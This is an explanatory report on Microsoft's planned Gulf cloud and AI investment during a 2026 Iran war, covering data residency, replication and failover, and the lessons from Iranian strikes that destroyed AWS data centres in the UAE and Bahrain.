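# Digital resilience in Microsoft's Gulf cloud and AI plan during the 2026 Iran war

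## Background: the announcement, the war and how a cloud is laid out

On 23 September 2026 Microsoft's vice chair and president, Brad Smith, announced that the company plans to invest more than $10 billion by 2030 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. Digital resilience, roughly the ability to keep data and essential services available during a disruption such as a war, is to be a key part of its strategy there. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft was keeping every investment it had planned before the fighting and adding to them (carried by Geo News as *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience*, 2026). The company presented the plan at the UN General Assembly as a framework with the four states (Combs, *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The United States and Israel had been at war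 with Iran since February, and Iranian drones had already damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain beyond full repair. This raises the question of why a company would keep building data centres, which are large, expensive and immovable, within range of those drones.

The answer depends partly on how dangerous the Gulf was in September and has been since, and partly on how much a cloud provider's customers lose when a building burns.

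### The war from February to December 2026

On 28 February US and Israeli forces struck Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within hours Iran fired back at Israel and at Arab states that host US forces. All four countries in Microsoft's plan came under fire that day. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, named air bases in Qatar, Kuwait and the UAE among its targets. Saudi Arabia reported attacks on Riyadh and its Eastern Province.

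Iranian authorities said they were aiming at US bases and interests, and that any country that let its territory be used for attacks on Iran was a legitimate target. Missiles, drones and falling debris also hit airports, hotels, housing and energy plants. A strike on 28 March damaged an aluminium smelter in Abu Dhabi, and repairs may take up to a year. Civilian sites were therefore at risk, whether or not Iran intended to hit them.

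The reported totals for the opening weeks indicate the scale, but they understate Kuwait's share because its figures end eight days before the others.

| Country | Missiles | Drones | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 342 | 1,699 | 18 March |
| Kuwait | 237 | 445 | 10 March |
| Saudi Arabia | at least 38 | 435 | 18 March |
| Bahrain | 132 | 234 | 18 March |
| Qatar | 203 | 87 | 18 March |

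Drones made up about five in six of the weapons aimed at the UAE. Shooting them down uses up interceptors, and by 29 March analysts at the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, estimated that the UAE and Kuwait had used some 75% of their Patriot missiles and Bahrain as much as 87%. For a company planning to 2030, this depletion may matter more than the damage of any single week, because air defence depends on a stock of interceptors that has to be replenished.

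Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire dated 8 April. US President Donald Trump extended it on 21 April with no end date, but both sides broke it repeatedly. In June the US and Iranian presidents signed a more formal agreement, the Islamabad Memorandum, which gave negotiators 60 days to settle final terms. TheJournal.ie's *US-Iran deal to take ‘immediate effect’ after both sides sign agreement* (2026) reported on 18 June that the deal was already in force. It lasted three weeks, and on 8 July Kuwait's armed forces were again intercepting Iranian fire, according to Arab Times' *IRAN'S REPEAT ASSAULT ON KUWAIT, BAHRAIN DRAWS GLOBAL FURY* (2026). By 11 July Trump had declared the ceasefire over but said talks would continue, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (2026).

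Smith was speaking in wartime. On 2 September, three weeks before the announcement, the IRGC had said it was attacking US positions in Jordan, Bahrain and Iraq. The danger varied by country. Iran had largely spared the UAE since May, while several other Gulf countries still faced threats, according to the Reuters report in Geo News. The announcement also seems to have come near the start of a quiet spell. Iran resumed its strikes on US facilities in Bahrain in November after about two months without such attacks, according to an Associated Press report that The New Indian Express ran as *Iran widens Gulf attacks, targeting US air base in Kuwait* (2026).

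It ended in the middle of November. On the 18th Bahrain and Kuwait both said they had repelled air attacks, which followed US strikes on an Iranian island, according to Al-Monitor's *Gulf nations attacked after US strikes Iranian island* (2026). The National's *Iran attacks Kuwait in widening escalation* (2026) reported that a projectile had also hit a vessel of Abu Dhabi's state oil company in the Strait of Hormuz, injuring 11 people and leaving one missing. Saudi Arabia meanwhile shot down a missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement allied with Iran, according to *Live updates* (Vasundharadevi, Hilotin and Borbon, 2026). In October a Houthi missile had brought down parts of two terminals at Riyadh's main airport and killed 14 civilians. Late in November shrapnel from intercepted drones killed two Italian technicians at a Kuwaiti air-defence station.

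As of 5 December 2026, the war continues without a ceasefire. Iran rejected a Qatari peace plan on 28 October, and Trump has since said a peace treaty is no longer the aim. The US Navy is blockading Iranian ports, and tankers keep hitting mines or coming under fire in and around the Strait of Hormuz. The September description of the UAE as largely spared seems to hold on land but less so at sea. On 9 October an IRGC projectile hit a tanker off the UAE's coast, and the leaking oil closed beaches in three emirates. More recently, projectiles have struck tankers off Dibba and Fujairah, on the country's east coast.

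### How a cloud is laid out

A cloud provider rents out computing and storage so that customers don't need their own machines. Companies that do this at global scale, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are called hyperscalers. Their buildings follow a common pattern, which is easiest to see by following one customer. Suppose a Gulf bank runs its payment system on such a cloud. The bank and all the figures that follow are invented.

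The machines are in a data centre, a building that houses servers and heavy power and cooling equipment. An availability zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network. The provider designs zones to fail separately, so a burnt-out transformer in one should not stop the others. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that the provider offers to customers as a single location. The bank's home region has three zones about 50 kilometres apart. The provider has another region in Europe, 5,000 kilometres away.

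When a customer pays a bill, the bank wants the record of that payment copied to more than one place. This is called replication, and the bank can do it in two ways.

With synchronous replication, the system confirms a payment only after a second site has also stored it. If the first site then fails, every confirmed payment survives, but each payment has to wait for a signal to reach the second site and return. Light travels through glass fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so the round trip takes half a millisecond to a zone 50 kilometres away and 50 milliseconds to Europe. If a payment takes ten such steps in a row, the nearby copy adds 5 milliseconds and the European copy adds half a second, a delay few banks would accept on every payment.

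With asynchronous replication, the system confirms the payment at once and sends the copy a little later. Distance hardly slows the customer down, but the far copy always lags. If it is 30 seconds behind when the home region fails, and the bank handles 200 payments a second, 6,000 payments are lost. The usual compromise is to copy synchronously between zones and asynchronously between distant regions.

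Failover means moving a service to another site when the one it runs on stops working. Besides a copy of the data, the other site needs free machines, current software and a network that sends customers to the new address. Engineers therefore distinguish the recovery point, which is how much recent data a bank may lose, from the recovery time, which is how long its service may be down. A bank can have a perfect copy of its records and still be shut for two days because it has no machines to run its service on.

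| What the bank loses | Where the service goes | Data lost | Time down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One zone | Another zone in the home region | None | Minutes |
| The whole home region | The European region | Up to 30 seconds of payments | Hours, or less with spare machines and practice |
| The whole home region, with no copy outside it | Nowhere | Possibly everything | Until someone rebuilds |

The bank in the last row may have no choice, even though its setup looks negligent. Many governments impose data residency, a rule that certain data must be stored inside the country, which keeps it away from foreign governments. If the bank's records fall under such a rule and the country has only one region, the European copy is illegal and every copy has to stay within reach of the same attack.

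Sovereign cloud, which is easy to confuse with data residency, is a cloud service run under added controls that keep data and operations subject to one country's law. Those controls might include local staff or encryption keys that only the customer holds. They limit who can read the data or switch the service off, but they don't protect the data center from physical damage.

### What digital resilience means

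Journalists have used "digital resilience" rather loosely for Microsoft's plan. *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (Warner, 2026) described the whole sum as money to shore up the region's digital resilience. In the narrower Reuters account in Geo News, the money pays for infrastructure and operations in general, while a resilience initiative covers areas such as readiness and the protection of critical data. The difference matters because if every new server hall counts as resilience, the term just means more cloud capacity.

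Digital resilience can be defined as the ability of a country or organisation to keep its data safe and its essential digital services running through attack, damage or isolation. By this definition, a new data centre adds resilience only if some essential service can move to it and the event that destroys the old site is unlikely to destroy the new one too.

Cybersecurity is the separate task of keeping intruders out of systems. It does not stop a drone from setting fire to a server hall. But it does overlap with resilience. If an intruder deletes the bank's records, synchronous replication deletes them in the second zone almost immediately, because it copies every change. The bank then needs an older backup that the intruder could not reach, and keeping one is a resilience measure against a security failure.

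Ordinary reliability is harder to tell apart from resilience, since both rely on spare sites and failover. Reliability is about surviving equipment faults, and the arithmetic behind it assumes that faults in different places have little to do with each other. Say each of the bank's three zones has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three on the same day is

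1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

If there is also a one in 1,000 chance on any day of an enemy attack that takes out all three zones together, the chance of losing the region rises to about one in 1,000. That is a million times higher, although no equipment has become less reliable. A fourth zone in the same area would make the risk of all the zones failing independently a thousand times smaller, but it would barely reduce the risk from an attacker who can hit four buildings as easily as three. The real probabilities are unknown, and hitting several defended sites at once is certainly harder than hitting one. But a provider's record of surviving power cuts and failed disks is weak evidence of how it would do under attack.

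That is a reason to keep copies far away. Isolation, the last item in the definition, is a reason to keep one nearby, because an undamaged data centre is useless if the cables connecting it to its users are cut. If a bank moved its whole payment system to Europe, the system would be safe from drones over the Gulf, but the bank's customers could not pay for groceries if the country lost its international links. The bank would need one copy far enough away to survive an attack at home and another close enough to run when the country is cut off.

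## What Microsoft had built and promised before the war

Before the war, Microsoft's work in the Gulf focused on putting cloud regions inside Gulf states so that customers could keep their data in their own country and reach it quickly. When the fighting began, its regions in the UAE and Qatar were operating, its buildings in Saudi Arabia were finished but not yet open, and it had only an agreement in Kuwait.

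### The sites, from Dubai to Kuwait

Microsoft opened its first Gulf cloud regions in the UAE on 19 June 2019, one in Dubai and one in Abu Dhabi, ahead of Amazon and Google, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft beats Amazon and Google to opens its first cloud region* (2019). The main selling point was data residency. Microsoft (2019) told customers that storing data in the country would help public bodies and companies comply with local rules, which had been an obstacle to using the cloud. Early users included Dubai Airports, Etihad Airways, Mashreq Bank and the payments company Network International, so essential services were moving onto these sites almost seven years before the war.

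Microsoft chose the two cities as a pair, partly so that one could help the other recover from a failure, according to Verdict (2019). They are roughly 130 kilometres apart. If a flood or grid fault took out one region, a customer could move to the other and still obey a rule that its data must not leave the UAE. This works well around the limits that residency rules usually place on recovery, but only if the failure stays in one city, and Iran had enough drones to try to hit both.

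Microsoft next opened a single region in Qatar, on 31 August 2022. Microsoft (2022) described itself as the first hyperscaler to offer services from inside the country. Its customers there included the communications ministry and the committee organising that year's football World Cup. Because Qatar has no second Microsoft region, a customer whose data must stay in the country cannot fail over to another one.

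Microsoft (2024) announced on 4 December 2024 that it had finished construction on three sites in Saudi Arabia and expected to open them in 2026. The sites are in the Eastern Province, and each is a separate availability zone, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft completes construction of Saudi Arabia data center region*. In February 2026, the month the war began, Microsoft (2026) narrowed the opening date to the fourth quarter. It later specified November, but the software company Ifynx (2026) still listed the region as "soon" on the 28th of that month.

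The Eastern Province lies across the Gulf from Iran and was one of the two places where Saudi Arabia reported attacks on the first day of the war. A campaign against the province would threaten all three zones.

Microsoft's cloud region in Kuwait was still only a plan. On 6 March 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced a partnership with the Kuwaiti government that "intends to establish" a region, but gave no opening date or investment figure. In the same announcement, a Microsoft executive referred to "the launch of our new AI powered Azure Region" (Azure is Microsoft's cloud), which makes the project sound much further along than it was. The government also agreed to give its employees Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, so it was planning to rely more on Microsoft's cloud before any of that cloud was located in Kuwait.

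### The $15.2 billion for the UAE

Microsoft also spent heavily on AI in the UAE. In November 2025, it put its total spending in the country at $15.2 billion from 2023 to the end of 2029 (Microsoft, 2025). Its unusually detailed breakdown separates capital expenditure (lasting assets such as buildings and chips) from operating expenditure (running costs such as power and staff).

| | 2023 to end of 2025 | 2026 to end of 2029 |
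|---|---|---|
| Stake in the AI company G42 | $1.5 billion | None listed |
| Capital expenditure | Over $4.6 billion | Over $5.5 billion |
| Operating expenditure and cost of goods sold | Over $1.2 billion | Almost $2.4 billion |
| Total | Just over $7.3 billion | Over $7.9 billion |

The second total is larger, but it covers four years instead of three. Without the G42 stake, Microsoft's spending averages about $1.9 billion a year in the first period and $2 billion a year in the second. Capital expenditure falls slightly, from about $1.5 billion a year to $1.4 billion, while running costs rise. The initiative began partway through 2023, so the early pace was probably faster than these averages. Before the war, Microsoft therefore planned to keep building at roughly the same speed and to pay for running what was already there. If it kept to its schedule, it had spent nearly half the money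 before the first strike.

This was a very large commitment to one country by Microsoft's own standards. Smith had announced similar packages in Indonesia, France and the UK, but they were usually worth about $2–3 billion, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). Microsoft justified the scale by citing demand. It estimated that 59.4% of people in the UAE used generative AI, the highest share in the world, and said it had difficulty keeping pace with customer demand there.

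Smith told Reuters that AI data centres took by far the biggest share of both past and planned spending, in an interview carried by Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE* (2025). Microsoft listed no item for resilience. Some of the new capacity could still back up other services, but a data centre full of AI chips is a poor substitute for a bank's lost payment system unless someone has set it up for that job in advance.

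The largest project Microsoft announced with this money was a 200-megawatt expansion of data-centre capacity. The industry measures capacity in megawatts because the power supply limits how many chips a building can run. Khazna Data Centers, a subsidiary of G42, is to deliver the expansion, and the first part should come online before the end of 2026, according to Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE’s digital future with major data centre expansion*.

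### G42 and the chip licences

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser. In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake and that Smith would join the board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems onto Azure. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest, had announced in March that it would move its data centre to Azure too, using added sovereign controls from another G42 subsidiary. The G42 deal gave Microsoft a construction partner and moved more of the country's important systems into Microsoft's buildings.

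The partnership worried people in Washington. A US House committee had found that G42 had "extensive ties" to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). G42 promised to remove equipment made by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and sold its holdings in Chinese firms. But Bloomberg reported that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon had taken over those holdings, which makes the sale less reassuring.

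Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a binding contract between the two companies that they drew up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on who their customers are.

These assurances mattered because Microsoft needed licences from the US Commerce Department to send advanced graphics processing units (GPUs) to the UAE. Training and running large AI models takes GPUs, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Microsoft received the licences in two rounds.

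Under the Biden administration, Microsoft built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the country, using a mix of A100s and two newer models. Axios learned the terms of one licence, approved in September 2024, from people familiar with the deal. Microsoft had to keep several groups out of the facility:

- personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, a list that includes China
- anyone on the Commerce Department's list of restricted parties
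- people working for any organisation with its headquarters in China
- individuals under US Treasury sanctions

The licence also barred Microsoft from letting people from the embargoed countries use the chips to train models.

The Trump administration approved the second round in September 2025, allowing Microsoft to ship Nvidia's much more powerful GB300 chips, with the combined computing power of another 60,400 A100s. Together the two rounds would give Microsoft almost four times the capacity of the first alone. The Associated Press noted in *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), published by Fortune, that Trump had said such chips would not leave the United States. Microsoft described the new safeguards as "updated and stringent" but did not list them.

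Later that November the Commerce Department separately approved chip sales to G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company. Each may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That limit represents far more computing power than Microsoft's 60,400, which was counted in A100s, because one GB300 does the work of several A100s. The department made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported.

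The known conditions of Microsoft's 2024 licence all concern who may enter the building or use the machines. American officials were worried about China getting the technology, and checks on visitors and customers are a reasonable way to address that. The agreement with G42 also covers physical security, but in a data centre the term usually means guards, fences and locked cages, which would not stop a drone.

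### Ukraine, 2022: moving a government's data abroad

Microsoft had already dealt with a war in which missiles threatened data centres. It published its conclusions in *Defending Ukraine* in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion began.

Ukrainian law had long prohibited public authorities from processing or storing data in the public cloud, which many customers share. A week before Russia's invasion, the government was still running entirely on servers in its own buildings, so the location of at least some state records was easy to guess. On 17 February 2022, parliament amended the data protection law to allow government data into the public cloud. Because cloud providers had data centres elsewhere in Europe, the change also let the data leave the country.

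Over ten weeks, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and more than 90 officials across the government worked with Microsoft to transfer many of the central government's most important operations and data. Microsoft committed $107 million in free technology services, and by June the effort had reached 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Ukraine conflict is 'the first hybrid war'* reported a faster timeline from Smith, with 16 of 17 ministries moved "within days". Both accounts may be true if the most urgent data moved within days and the rest followed. The ten-week account is the better guide for anyone planning such a move, because a service needs more than its data to run somewhere else.

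One of Russia's early missile strikes targeted a government data centre, and its hackers used "wiper" software, which destroys data, against the government's own networks. Microsoft argued that these attacks had limited effect partly because the data and operations were no longer only at the old sites.

It concluded from this that defending against an invasion now requires most countries to be able to spread their digital operations and data across borders. It defined the key to wartime digital resilience as "the ability quickly to move data outside the country" while still connecting to it and relying on it. At Davos, Smith argued for dispersing assets so that no single attack can reach them all, according to GZERO Media's *Brad Smith*. Computer Weekly also quoted him as saying that "you are most safe when people don't know where your data is".

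Microsoft sells cloud services, so it had an interest in this conclusion. It also credited better cyber defences for Ukraine's survival online, and nobody can determine how much each contributed. But the physical part of the argument doesn't require trusting Microsoft, since a land registry with a copy in another country survives the loss of its server room.

The conclusion was in tension with what Microsoft was selling in the Gulf. In *Defending Ukraine*, Microsoft granted that keeping government data in "sovereign" data centres inside a country's own borders has some appeal for national security in peacetime, but warned that war creates very different needs. Microsoft had opened its UAE regions three years before the report, with data residency as a leading attraction, and it opened its Qatar region two months after the report. The two positions are consistent as long as the customer can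 send a copy of its data abroad when war comes. Ukraine could do so because parliament changed the law in time and because Microsoft had already spent $12 billion on data centres across Europe, which could hold the data.

### Europe, 2025: a promise to stay switched on

By 2025 Microsoft was using the same phrase for a different problem, the threat of a legal order from its own government. On 30 April it made five "digital commitments" to Europe, including one to uphold the continent's digital resilience in times of geopolitical volatility. European customers feared that tension between Washington and Europe would disrupt their services, and Microsoft pledged to fight any US order to halt its European data centres, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft Pledges to Protect European Operations and Unveils Data Center Expansion* (2025).

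Microsoft's firmest commitment was to promptly contest any government order to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe, using every legal means available, including going to court. It said it would write this commitment into all its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, which would make it binding on the parent company and every subsidiary.

This obliges Microsoft to fight the order, but it might lose. It therefore also promised to name European partners that could keep services going if a court ever forced it to stop. It would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give those partners the legal right to use them. In effect, the partners would be a failover for the operator, running the same data centres in Microsoft's place. Microsoft also promised that a board made up entirely of European nationals would oversee its data-centre operations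 on the continent.

To reassure Europeans that it would not walk away, Microsoft told them, "These investments aren't on wheels." A company with permanent buildings has to respect local law, which is reassuring in a trade dispute, but being unable to move those buildings is the main problem under bombardment. A year later, two Microsoft executives were still describing the goal as technology that stays "available, secure, and under customer control", as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments*. A Gulf government might well want a similar contract, because it too depends on an American company that answers to American courts, but winning a lawsuit in Washington would not restore a burnt-out server hall in Dubai.

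### A cloud inside the war zone

Ukraine is the closer precedent for the Gulf. The Ukrainian state's own server rooms were in danger, and the cloud was safer because its data centres were in countries that were not at war, but Microsoft's Gulf cloud sites are in the countries under attack. If a ministry in Doha or Abu Dhabi had followed the standard advice and moved from its own server room into Microsoft's local region, its data was still within range of the same missiles.

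Moving data across a border is not enough to protect it either. In its 2025 commitments, Microsoft wrote that Ukraine's data had gone "outside the range of cruise missile and air attacks". Russian cruise missiles can reach far into Europe, so the border probably protected the data more than the distance did. To hit the copies, Russia would have had to attack another country, quite possibly a NATO member. Iran did attack its neighbours, so if a Qatari ministry had copied its records to Dubai, they would still have been in a country under attack.

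A Gulf government could still do what Ukraine did and send a copy of its records to Europe, where Microsoft expected to have more than 200 data centres by 2027. It would need a law that permits this, and it would have to accept the delay and the dependence on long cables. The buildings and chips, which take up most of the $15.2 billion, would have to stay in the Gulf.

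## The strikes on Amazon's data centres and what they showed

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had set up its Gulf data centres much as Microsoft had. It opened a region in Bahrain in 2019 and another in the UAE in 2022 (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026), each with three availability zones. The strikes on Amazon's data centres are the best available evidence of how a strike would affect Microsoft's sites and customers.

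### The first strikes

On Sunday 1 March, the second day of the war, one AWS zone in the UAE lost power at 4:51 pm. The first public explanation was a "localized power issue", according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), an incident log from Alkira, a networking company that runs on AWS. AWS then said that "objects" had hit its buildings and caused "sparks and fire". About 60 of its services were down by then, 404 Media reported in *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

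On 2 March AWS confirmed that the objects were drones. Two had hit its UAE sites directly, and another had landed close enough to a Bahrain site to damage it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, places the UAE strikes before sunrise. But the log shows the outage starting at 4:51 a.m. US Pacific time, which was 4:51 p.m. in the UAE, so RUSI may have mistaken Pacific time for local time.

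The drones damaged the structure of the buildings and cut their power, and firefighting added water damage, according to the AWS statement in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). In the UAE this badly impaired two of the three zones, which AWS calls mec1-az2 and mec1-az3. The third, mec1-az1, kept running, but some services in it faltered because they relied on the other two. The failures reached the basic parts from which customers build everything else:

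- EC2, which rents out virtual machines
- S3, which stores files
- the databases DynamoDB and RDS
- the console and command-line tools that customers use to control their systems

Losing the control tools was a particular problem because customers needed them to move their systems out of the region. The tools were working again by 3 March, but most of the underlying services were still offline, according to Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026), another log from a company with customers in the region.

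The public felt the outage through banks and apps. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank all reported serious problems, as did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and the ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem went down (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). First Abu Dhabi Bank had announced two years earlier that it would move its data centre to Microsoft's Azure, but it evidently still depended on Amazon for something, perhaps through a supplier. Few governments could have predicted which services would fail because, as RUSI points out, most lack a detailed picture of which critical services depend on which data centres.

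### How customers moved out

AWS advised customers to start leaving at once. It told them to activate their disaster recovery plans, restore from backups in other regions, and send traffic to the United States, Europe or Asia.

A company with a recent backup in Frankfurt could rebuild there, but a company without one had to copy its data out of a damaged region using storage and database services that were themselves failing. AWS therefore worked first on S3 and DynamoDB, the storage and database services that many of its other services need. It changed their software so that they could run without the damaged buildings, and also prioritised the tools for copying data out.

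On 10 March AWS was still limiting how fast customers could use S3 in the UAE, according to Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026). By then Securiti, which manages records of people's consent to the use of their data, had reconnected to its UAE database and was offering to help customers copy those records abroad.

Moving to another zone in the same region was not always possible either. Kong, a company whose software manages traffic between programs, tried to move its service to other zones in Bahrain and found that critical AWS services there weren't responding. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that the company had a read-only version working by the evening of 2 March, so customers could connect but could not change their settings. A zone with intact buildings may still be of little use as a backup if services shared by every zone have stopped.

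Christian describes government agencies, banks and healthcare providers that had to wait out the outage because data residency rules barred them from moving their data abroad. Christian names none of them, so it is hard to tell how many there were or whether regulators made exceptions.

### Bahrain goes offline

In early March Bahrain seemed the less badly affected of the two regions. Only one of its zones was damaged, and AWS expected the recovery to take at least a day. The database company MongoDB told customers on 2 March that databases and backups in Bahrain should remain operational. On 26 March it warned them that they could no longer modify databases there. By 1 April those databases were not running, and customers could neither move them nor restore them from backup, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

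A MongoDB customer whose only copy of its data was in Bahrain had a little over three weeks to move it elsewhere. Other AWS customers may have had more time or less. Anyone who waited because some zones were undamaged could easily have run out of time.

It isn't clear what went wrong in late March. Amazon said in an undated statement that the conflict had disrupted the region and asked customers to continue migrating. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) dates the loss of a second zone to April and says this loss took the whole region offline. MongoDB's log suggests serious trouble started some days earlier.

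On 1 April an Iranian strike set fire to the Hamala headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecoms company, which hosted AWS equipment at the site. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire and blamed "Iranian aggression". Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) attributes the damage to missiles. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, citing the Financial Times, describes a drone strike on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain that day. The two sources probably describe the same attack.

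Morales reported in *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* that an internal AWS memo from about this time described zones in both regions as "hard down", meaning completely unavailable, and gave no date for their return. On 30 April AWS told customers that repairs would take several months. By then it had stopped billing them in both regions.

On 21 July the IRGC claimed one more attack, saying its cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain (Kamiar, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). Bahrain, the United States and Amazon did not respond at the time, and Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) noted that nobody could independently verify the claim. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* pointed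 out that there was no visible effect on Amazon's services because the company had long since moved its customers elsewhere. The region had been offline for more than three months, so even a direct hit would have interrupted nothing, though it could have destroyed disks that engineers hoped to read.

### What AWS could not recover

On 15 September AWS posted two updates saying that it could not restore access to anything customers had kept only in the UAE availability zone (AZ) mec1-az2 or only in the Bahrain region. The damage in Bahrain had reached several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", in AWS's words, quoted in CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain*.

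What a customer lost for good therefore depended on where its copies were.

| Where the customer's data was | Position on 15 September |
|---|---|
| Only in the UAE zone mec1-az2 | AWS cannot restore access |
| In another UAE zone, or in a service spread across the UAE region | AWS is still working on recovery |
| Only in Bahrain, whether in one zone or several | AWS cannot restore access |
| In either country, with a copy in a region elsewhere | The copy survives, without any changes made after the last copying |

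In Bahrain, customers who had paid to spread their data over every zone ended up no better off than those who had used just one. In the UAE, the extra zones may still have been worth paying for, since AWS has not given up on the other two. But AWS now counts mec1-az1, which was working normally on 2 March, among the affected zones, so six months into the war every zone in both regions had been affected.

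AWS has not published how much data it lost or how many customers lost data. It said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible. This is plausible, given how long it had been urging them to leave, but the rest could include many small companies with one database and no backup abroad. Customers that are running again may also have lost some older records.

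AWS also hasn't explained why several months of repairs turned into permanent loss. The July attack may have destroyed equipment in Bahrain that could still have been repaired. Or engineers may have found, once they could inspect the buildings properly, that fire and water had already ruined the disks in the spring.

Amazon says it will stay in both the UAE and Bahrain. It is already replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised news on restoring services there "in the coming months". For Bahrain, it has spoken of supporting customers "in the long term" and promised only another update in early 2027.

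### Why three zones were not enough

AWS designs a region to survive the loss of one zone. Three zones is a sensible number for this because of the way many databases guard against errors.

The invented bank has a copy of its accounts in each of three zones. If the network between the zones broke and each side went on accepting payments, the copies would soon show different balances. To prevent this, the database accepts new payments only while a majority of the copies can reach one another. If one zone burns down, the other two copies still form a majority and the bank keeps taking payments. If two burn down, the last copy is intact but stops taking payments, because one copy out of three is not a majority.

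MongoDB's database follows this kind of majority rule, so one of the company's suggestions on 2 March was to add voting copies in another region. With enough of them, the surviving copy is part of a majority again and the database can restart.

The design therefore handles the loss of one zone well but the loss of two badly. Whether that is good enough depends on how often two zones fail together. The usual assumption that zones fail independently can make estimates of this very wrong, even when the estimated risk to each zone is correct. The following figures are invented.

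Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and the losses have nothing to do with one another. There are three ways to lose exactly two zones, and one way to lose all three, so the chance of losing two or more is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%.

That is roughly once in 3,400 years. Now suppose the danger is war. There is a 2.5% chance each year of a campaign against the region, and a campaign hits each zone with 40% probability. Any single zone still has a 1% chance of being lost, because 0.025 × 0.4 = 0.01. But once a campaign has started, the chance of losing two or more zones is

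3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

Multiplying by the 2.5% chance of a campaign gives 0.88%, or about once in 114 years. This probability is about 30 times the first figure.

| | Independent losses | Losses from one campaign |
|---|---|---|
| A particular zone is lost | 1% | 1% |
| Two or more zones are lost | 0.03% | 0.88% |
| All three zones are lost | 0.0001% | 0.16% |
| At least one more zone is lost, given that one already is | 2% | 64% |

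A customer who asked only how safe each zone was would get the same answer in both cases. The last row is the most useful for a customer deciding what to do during a war. After an ordinary fire, the other zones are about as safe as they were the day before, and the customer can stay while the provider makes repairs. After a drone strike, the first loss is evidence that a campaign is under way, so it makes sense to copy everything out while the other zones still work. Bahrain lost one zone at the start of March and the rest within about a month.

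The result depends on how destructive a campaign is. If the same 1% risk to each zone came from a 10% chance of a campaign that hit each zone with only 10% probability, the chance of losing two or more zones would be 0.28%, about nine times the figure for independent losses. Air defences that stop most drones therefore protect individual buildings and also make it less likely that several are lost together. However, the example assumes that hits within a campaign are independent. The true risk would be higher if an attacker had decided to destroy one company's region, because it would move on to the next building after hitting the first.

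One war provides too little evidence to put real numbers into this calculation, but the 40% does not look absurd. Data centres are large and conspicuous, and much of their cooling and power equipment stands in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline (cited in Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Such a hit should leave the disks readable. Destroying the data takes fire, water or a strike on the server hall itself, so outages should be more common than permanent data losses.

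Moving the zones further apart would help a little in the UAE and hardly at all in Bahrain, whose main island is only about 50 kilometres long. Protection against this sort of loss requires a copy outside the region.

### Iran's reasons

According to Kahn, the Iranian state-run news agency Fars said that Iran had deliberately attacked the Bahrain site to learn how such data centres were helping the enemy's military and intelligence services. This reason is odd, because attacking a data centre is not a good way to find out what it is used for. heise online's *Iran* cautioned that the statement could be a justification invented after accidental hits.

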